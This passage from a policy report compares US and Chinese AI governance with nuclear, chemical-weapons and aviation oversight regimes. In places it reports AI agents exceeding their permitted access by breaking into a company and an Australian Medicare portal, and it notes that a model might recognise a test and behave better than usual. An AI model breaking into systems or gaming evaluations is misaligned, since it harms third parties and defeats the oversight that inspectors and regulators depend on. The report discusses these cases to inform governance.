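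Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what information each side would give the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time. On 10 November Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant a warning, or what the other side should do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

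The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the channel might convey little information. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, so there was no obvious Chinese victim to warn. They also entered an Australian government portal, but Australia is not part of the channel. Above all, the US government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for about two months. A channel between governments needs a requirement that companies report incidents. In the United States, that requirement so far comes from California, and these cases did not meet its threshold.

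### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. In a speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. China did not mention such an exchange in its public summary of the dialogue.

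Xi and Trump discussed AI. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global regulation. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting does not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This agreement applies to armies and does not restrain companies.

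If the leaders' own conversation counts as the "next exchange", the November round took place as The Korea Times had expected. Neither government is known to have held a separate session with technical experts or announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have a trade truce to settle before it expires on 10 January. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks farm trade will be much easier to advance than AI and chips.

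### The comparison with Cold War hotlines

Some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teletype, a machine that sends typed messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages had taken hours to deliver and decode, and the two governments signed an agreement the following June to speed them up. An annex specified the cable route, a backup radio link, the equipment and how to encrypt the messages, and the line opened on 30 August 1963. Two months after the summit, the AI channel had no published equivalent of that annex.

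The more useful comparison is a later agreement, from 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They could describe in one sentence what they were worried about. For AI, governments would have to decide whether an agreement should cover a stolen model, an escaped agent that did no damage, or a cyberattack that might have been a human's work. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

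A hotline also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The September summit may help, since the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

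Hotlines are meant only to stop a war that neither side wants. The Washington–Moscow hotline did not let either government inspect the other's missiles. The AI channel could likewise prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without making any developer explain its actions.

### The limits of national control

The table puts these measures to the five questions.

| | Whom does it bind? | What must developers disclose? | Who checks? | Who judges? | What follows a breach? |
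|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Federal agencies; developers can volunteer | Nothing, unless they take part | Security agencies | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Nothing under the order |
| US export controls | Companies that supply controlled technology | Whatever a licence application requires | The Commerce Department | The same department, with little court review | Lost sales, fines or prison |
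| California and New York (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | State offices read the reports | Courts, if the attorney general sues | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Chinese registration | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Test results and details of the algorithm | The CAC and local officials | The CAC | Corrections, suspension or a fine |
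| US–China channel | The two governments, politically | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

Export controls, the strongest measure in the table, are also among the hardest for outsiders to examine. The tests for covered models are classified, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its access framework. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of what a model can hack would help criminals. But a foreign government that relies on Washington's judgement cannot find out what Washington tested or decided to overlook. In China, companies' security assessments are not public either.

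Officials in both countries also have wide discretion. The US government can block one company's model and only ask another company to delay, and it does not have to publish the standard it applied to either. It also has reasons besides security to favour or punish developers. The administration had been in an open dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use of its models. On 5 June, a week before the withdrawal, Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The security concern about Anthropic's models may have been genuine, but nobody outside the government can confirm that without published reasons.

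Foreigners have no standing in most of these arrangements. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, not to protect them from harm, and the US executive order concerns American networks and security. Australia could not have used any of the measures in the table to make OpenAI hand over its records. US government interventions can also hurt foreign customers. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in July that the embargo on Anthropic's models had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI, presumably because businesses abroad will hesitate to build on a model they could lose access to without warning.

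Both governments want their companies to win, and the US executive order lists "our global AI dominance" among its aims. Each side has also suspected that calls for restraint are a trick to help the other. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to give the United States an advantage. A regulator with this outlook will act against a domestic developer that threatens national security, as the US government did in June, but may be much less willing to slow one down for putting a third country at risk.

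Each country can also pressure the other's developers by restricting supplies. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China has its own controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. Such controls could in principle support a safety agreement, for example if chip licences were conditional on inspections. For now both governments use them to compete, and MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls out of the AI talks so that the talks can survive.

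### How each government defends its approach

The US government argues that the country leads the world in AI because it refuses to impose burdensome rules on the industry. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue with China but repeated his warning against global governance. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead is the best defence, because attackers are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

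Defenders benefit from having better models than attackers, and the executive order tries to get them to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The US government also acted within days in June, while the EU had to wait two years after its AI Act entered into force before it could fine a frontier developer. But the agents known to have broken into outside systems in 2026 came from American companies, so a larger American lead would not have protected their victims. The June intervention was fast because one department could act alone, and the same department could decide not to act next time without having to explain why.

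China says in its defence that it regulates its companies at home and supports common rules abroad. It can fairly say that its security assessments of public AI services are compulsory, while American developers still choose whether to let their government test a model before release. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told American visitors in October that the two countries have the capability and responsibility to govern AI together, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). This position leaves more room for an international agreement than the American one does.

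China's national control over AI is hard to test. Its registration system mostly checks what a model says to Chinese users, and several leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download and no regulator can recall. China has not proposed a rule that would let another country's experts examine a Chinese model or its incident records. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the US and Chinese governments begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. They could start with incidents that companies have already made public and identify which ones each government would have wanted to hear about.

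## Nuclear and chemical inspection

A government that wants to know what happens inside an American or Chinese AI company depends on the company or its host state to tell it. For two other dangerous technologies, treaties provide for international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private chemical plants in more than 80 countries. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, partly because germs, like AI models, are easy to copy.

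### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all its nuclear material.

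In return, the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* recognises the right of all members to civilian nuclear technology and requires them all to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards will apply. A government that wants to buy a reactor therefore has a commercial reason to admit inspectors.

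The treaty binds states unequally. It does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, although they have volunteered selected facilities and can withdraw material from them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and accept inspection only of particular items. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. An AI treaty with the same structure would probably exempt the United States and China, which host nearly all the companies it would be meant to control.

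### How nuclear safeguards work

A state first declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility that handles it. The agency then keeps accounts of the material. The opening stock, plus what comes in, minus what goes out, should equal the stock at the end of the period. Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should then hold 70 kg. If inspectors measure only 61 kg, they need an explanation for the 9 kg difference.

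Inspectors use the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as roughly the amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the store in the example has lost more than one significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The total weight of uranium containing that much uranium-235 depends on the enrichment, and is about 28 kg at 90% and about 42 kg at 60%.

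Inspectors also have to come in time. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would need one to three months if the plutonium was still in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. Yearly visits might be enough for fresh reactor fuel but would be far too infrequent for separated plutonium.

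These numbers are partly political. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, which its members would have to pay for. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the quantities to about an eighth. Inspectors can still do useful work with a disputed number because everyone knows which number applies.

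Accounting works best when the material comes in items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies. It is harder at a plant that processes liquids and powders. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, they could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras, which record what moves between visits. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, weigh and sample material, and look for tricks, such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another facility for the inspection.

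In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the director general reports it to the IAEA's board of 35 governments. The board can find a state in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto. It then reports the state to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states have vetoes.

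### Iraq: the undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), the declared buildings took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors did not look at the rest. For more than ten years, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme separate from its declared activities (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

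The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors. Thorne, who led one of the inspections, describes how his colleagues arrived unannounced at a military camp and the guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying equipment for enriching uranium. Iraq later declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The inspectors had extraordinary powers and help from foreign intelligence agencies, neither of which was available for the routine visits before the war.

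The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of May 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared material. They can ask to see other buildings on a nuclear site, often at a day's notice or less, and take samples that reveal traces of past work. But the protocol is voluntary, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol*. The IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use in 75 of the states that have both the protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force. It was still evaluating another 63 when the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* appeared in June 2026.

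AI inspectors who check only what a company declares will repeat the mistake made in Iraq and miss whatever the company leaves out. An AI inspectorate would need the right to look at internal tests, where most of the 2026 break-ins began.

### North Korea and Iran: detection without enforcement

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992, and inspectors detected a problem within months. The plutonium and nuclear waste it declared did not match the IAEA's analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium. According to a historical account published by the United Nations, American satellite images also showed two undeclared structures that the authorities had tried to disguise by planting trees. North Korea refused to let inspectors see the structures.

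The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its known plutonium facilities. In December 2002 it cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it had left the NPT. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than thirteen years after the board's finding.

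Iran's case is still open. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. The finding concerned years of poor cooperation over nuclear material at undeclared sites. On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel's bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

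Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. New sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). At a Security Council meeting in October, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November he told the board that the only inspections in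 the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran says the American and Israeli attacks caused the disruption it is now blamed for, Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. The attacks explain why inspectors could not work during the bombing, but the investigation into undeclared sites began years earlier. Pressure also backfired in November 2025, when a board resolution prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on resuming inspections, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). Other governments may conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy target it.

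The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of old UN sanctions. After a complaint, they would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China do not accept that they are valid. An AI agreement could likewise apply penalties automatically unless governments agree to waive them, but the host states would have to accept this in advance.

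### Reporting a nuclear accident

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a closer model for the AI break-ins than the NPT, because it deals with accidents rather than secret weapons. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials traced the contamination to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening.

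Governments adopted the convention five months later, and it took effect in October. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident on its territory has released or may release radiation that could matter for another country's safety. It can tell the affected states directly or through the IAEA. The convention lists what to report, including the accident's time, exact location and probable cause, the material released and the weather that may carry it. The United States, China and Russia have all joined. States can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

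The US–China incident channel lacks the convention's list of what a notice must contain. An AI version of that list might include the model involved, the systems it entered, what it read or changed, and whether it is still running. OpenAI could have sent Australia most of that information in August 2026, when it found out about the Medicare breach. The convention also applies whenever a dangerous release may cross a border, even without proof that anyone has come to harm.

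The nuclear convention has no inspectors and no penalties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to harm people there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country has admitted to an accident.

Monitors at least detected the radioactive cloud, which showed that something had happened. An AI agent that enters a foreign server leaves no similar physical trace for a third country to measure, so a notification treaty for AI would depend much more on national laws that require companies to report.

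### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Nuclear liability law is the part of the regime that deals most directly with companies. The Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mostly western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to all, set similar rules:

- The operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable, which means it must pay for the damage even if it was not careless.
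- Victims claim only from the operator, and cannot sue the companies that designed the plant or supplied its parts.
- The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee.
- The courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened, hear all the claims, and other member states must recognise their judgments. Foreign victims have the same rights as local ones.
- The operator's liability usually has a limit. Under the revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, it must be at least €700 million.

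Governments wrote these rules at the start of the civilian nuclear industry, rather than in response to a disaster, because suppliers and insurers would not take part if a single accident could bankrupt them. The industry accepted strict liability in exchange for a limit on how much it would have to pay and protection for its suppliers.

Membership has large gaps. The Soviet Union belonged to neither convention at the time of Chernobyl and paid other countries nothing, so governments such as Britain's compensated their own farmers. The United States has stayed out of both but joined a newer convention that follows the same principles and adds an international fund. China relies on its own law.

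The insurance can also be far too small. Japan's law required the operator of the Fukushima plant to have a guarantee of ¥120 billion. After the 2011 meltdowns, the operator had to pay more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over eighty times as much, and could do so only with government financing.

For AI, strict liability would remove the need to prove that a developer was careless, and a fixed court would settle the jurisdiction questions that complicated the Australian mayor's claim against OpenAI. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to examine the developer's safeguards. Insurers have inspected nuclear plants for decades but have much less experience of frontier AI. They might refuse to cover it, in which case compulsory insurance would amount to a ban unless a government shared the risk.

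An AI model's operator is also harder to identify than a reactor's, because a reactor has one licence holder, while several companies may adapt and run the same model. Making the developer pay for all damage would be simple for victims, but a business that connected the model to a bank's computers would have less reason to be careful. The definition of damage would have to be wider than in the original nuclear conventions, which cover only death, injury and damage to property.

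### How inspectors enter private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members. All of them have the same duties, so the United States and Russia had to destroy their stockpiles under inspection. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons declared worldwide.

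Private industry comes into the convention because many ordinary chemicals can also make weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even a newly invented one. For inspection, the convention relies on three lists, called schedules, and a fourth category for large plants:

| Category | Examples | What a plant may do or must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Only tiny amounts for research, medicine or protection; no state may hold more than one tonne in total |
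| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Must declare, usually above one tonne a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | Must declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Many common industrial products | Must declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year in total |

Each company sends its figures to an office in its own government, which passes them to the OPCW every year. The OPCW selects plants for routine inspection and relies heavily on random selection for the last two categories. It gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' for most others. Managers brief the inspectors, who then tour the plant, compare records with the declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The inspectors stay at most four days at a Schedule 2 plant and usually one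 day elsewhere.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 of these inspections a year, and it has done more than 4,000 since 1997. About 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit the average plant roughly once every two decades. In practice, they visit Schedule 2 plants more often and don't visit many others for years. Routine inspection gives honest companies a reason to keep good records, but a company that cheated carefully would have a fair chance of avoiding inspection.

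Companies worried that inspectors would steal their recipes. The convention lets a plant cover equipment or negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it answers their questions another way. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the OPCW. Inspectors can also analyse a sample on site with an instrument that compares it to a library of banned substances and reports only the matches, so they don't see what else the company makes.

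AI evaluators could use something similar. A developer might run an agreed test on its own computers and let an inspector see whether the model passed, without the weights leaving the building. The inspector would still need to know that the company had tested the right model. Unlike a chemical sample, a model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, and the inspector would need to rule that out.

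The Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies through national law. Every member must criminalise what the treaty prohibits, including when its citizens do it abroad, and give its authorities power to demand declarations from companies. The United States ratified the treaty in 1997, passed its law in 1998 and did not admit inspectors to private plants until 2000. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. Both exceptions are hard to reconcile with the treaty. Congress would probably demand the same exceptions for AI inspections, and China would want any exception the United States had.

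An OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in that country, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has ever used this power. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. Defenders say the threat deters cheating anyway, which is possible but hard to test after almost thirty years without a case.

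Syria shows the limits of what the OPCW can do to a government. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a state. Russia had repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council.

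### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans a whole class of weapons but created no inspectorate, and has only a support office of about four people. Members are supposed to exchange information on their laboratories every year, but many do not. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 over American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it.

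The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

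From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have required declarations from biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, random visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence and drug company secrets without catching cheats. The talks collapsed because they required consensus.

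The objection about detection was partly right. A biological weapons programme can grow all it needs from one small vial, so inspectors cannot detect it by looking for missing material. The same tanks can make a vaccine one week and a weapon the next, and workers can sterilise them before a visit. Supporters replied that visits would still make cheating harder and more expensive, and that no treaty catches everyone. Other governments' demands also made agreement difficult. China, Iran and others wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological technology, and Russia wanted narrower definitions. Because of American opposition, the remaining governments never had to find out whether they could agree.

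In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software might help spot suspicious patterns in trade or research, but inspectors would still have to visit laboratories.

### What carries over to AI

The table puts the five arrangements to the five questions.

| | Whom does it bind? | What must they disclose? | Who checks? | Who judges? | What follows a breach? |
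|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | NPT members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material and the design of facilities | IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's board | A report to the Security Council |
| Early notification | Member states | Accidents that may release radiation across a border | Nobody | Arbitrators or the ICJ, unless a state has opted out | No set penalty |
| Nuclear liability | States, which must legislate for plant operators | Proof of insurance | National regulators | The courts of one country | The operator pays the victims |
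| Chemical weapons | All members, which must legislate for companies | Stockpiles, listed chemicals and large plants | OPCW inspectors | OPCW members; national courts for companies | Penalties under national law; lost voting rights or a referral for a state |
| Biological weapons | All members | Laboratory data, by political agreement | Nobody | The Security Council, if it agrees to investigate | Whatever the Council decides |

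Nuclear accounting methods don't work well for the models themselves. Removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. In this respect frontier AI is closer to biology than to nuclear energy, so proposals for an international AI body usually start by counting chips and computing power.

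The comparison with germs is inexact because anyone who steals a model still needs a lot of computing power to run many copies of it. Training a new frontier model also takes a very large data centre. Such data centres are about as hard to hide as a big chemical plant, at least until training gets much cheaper.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. The NPT was designed to stop governments from building bombs, and its inspectors look for material that a state may have diverted. OPCW inspectors routinely enter factories owned by ordinary businesses, most of which have no interest in weapons. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, but there are so few that an inspectorate could visit each one several times a year with a fraction of the OPCW's staff. However, governments could ban chemical weapons while allowing fertiliser and plastics.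 They have not agreed which abilities a frontier model must not have, so inspectors would have no list to check models against.

Lists also go out of date. After a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, members took until November 2019 to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. It was the first change to the schedules since the treaty began. AI developers can release several generations of models in 20 months, so an AI treaty would have to let experts update the technical tests without a new round of negotiations.

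The regimes took even longer, except where they required very little of governments. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came into force thirteen years after that. The Additional Protocol followed six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Formal work on the chemical convention began in 1980 and took twelve years. Iraq's gassing of thousands of Kurds at Halabja in 1988 made the work more urgent. The chemical industry also helped by supporting the convention, since companies had hosted trial inspections and preferred rules they had helped to write. The notification convention took five months after Chernobyl because it required governments only to send a message.

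## Aviation, banking and ozone: rules enforced through market access

A country that falls short of the international rules for aviation, banking or the ozone layer can lose flights, investment or trade, because other countries' regulators and companies stop dealing with it. These rules rely much less on inspectors than the rules for chemical plants, which inspectors enter because the government has agreed to let them in.

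### How aviation standards get their force

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the world's aviation standards. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), or Chicago Convention, recognises in Article 1 that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Article 33 requires states to accept one another's certificates for aircraft and crews, but only if the standards behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. If a country neglects the standards, other states therefore have a legal reason to turn its aircraft away.

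ICAO's Council, a group of governments elected by the member states, sets standards on subjects from pilot licences to runway markings. It adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object, so governments do not have to ratify each one. The process still takes about two years on average.

ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* explains that a state that does not follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO then tells the other members. If a country marks its runways differently, for example, foreign pilots need to know before they land. This opt-out lets states stay in the system without agreeing on everything, but it works only if they are honest and organised enough to report their differences. ICAO's audits found that more than 70% of states had no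 effective system for identifying and reporting differences, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards.

The audits have been compulsory since 1999 and examine governments rather than airlines. Auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make airlines fix problems. ICAO publishes the scores and warns other members about serious dangers that a government has failed to correct, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft.

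States with large aviation markets can enforce ICAO standards by restricting airlines from countries that fall short. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign governments under a programme that an FAA order traces to a 1990 crash in New York, in which a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel while waiting to land and 73 people died. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if its oversight meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country face more inspections on the ground and can lose their permission to fly to the United States, according to the guide *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*. They usually keep their existing routes but cannot add new ones. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not open new US routes for more than two years, while their American competitors could.

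The European Union bans 154 airlines from flying to or over its territory (Delpero, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*, 2026). Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose authorities do not supervise them adequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). A well-run airline can therefore lose access to the European market because its regulator is weak, which gives it a reason to want a better regulator.

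Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU's list of banned airlines from its start in 2006 until June 2026. To get them off, the country's regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines and left only seven active, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The ban evidently gave the government a reason to act, but it took twenty years to succeed. Kyrgyz airlines could still fly to countries outside the EU in the meantime.

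### The Boeing 737 MAX

The manufacturer's host state, not ICAO, approves aircraft designs, and other countries usually accept its approval after a limited review of their own. This spares the manufacturer from repeating every test in dozens of countries, but passengers everywhere then depend on one regulator, which for Boeing is the FAA.

The FAA in turn relied on Boeing. For more than 50 years it has delegated some certification work to manufacturers' employees, as regulators elsewhere do, because those employees know the product and the agency has limited staff. Boeing therefore paid the people who checked its designs on the government's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and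 Infrastructure.

The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on just one of two sensors. Boeing later made the software much more powerful but did not send certification documents on the change to the FAA. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not (AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) summarises the findings).

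Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The US transport department's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. An AI developer could likewise follow every step of its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if the regulator learns only what the company chooses to explain.

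Regulators reacted to the second crash in a revealing order:

- **11 March:** China grounded the aircraft, and Indonesia followed about nine hours later. The FAA told other countries that the aircraft was still fit to fly.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and others grounded it or closed their airspace to it. European regulators mentioned that they had no direct access to the investigation. That evening the FAA's acting head said there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
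- **13 March:** Canada grounded the aircraft. The United States did so at 3 p.m., after Boeing had shown the FAA flight data in which the two flights looked alike, along with evidence from the crash site.

The FAA defends itself by saying that it acts on data, and the other regulators did act before anyone had established the cause. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, so Americans could suspect its motives. But the FAA had the best access to Boeing and still acted after dozens of regulators with less information. A host state's regulator may know more than any other but be slower to act, because it approved the product and works closely with the company.

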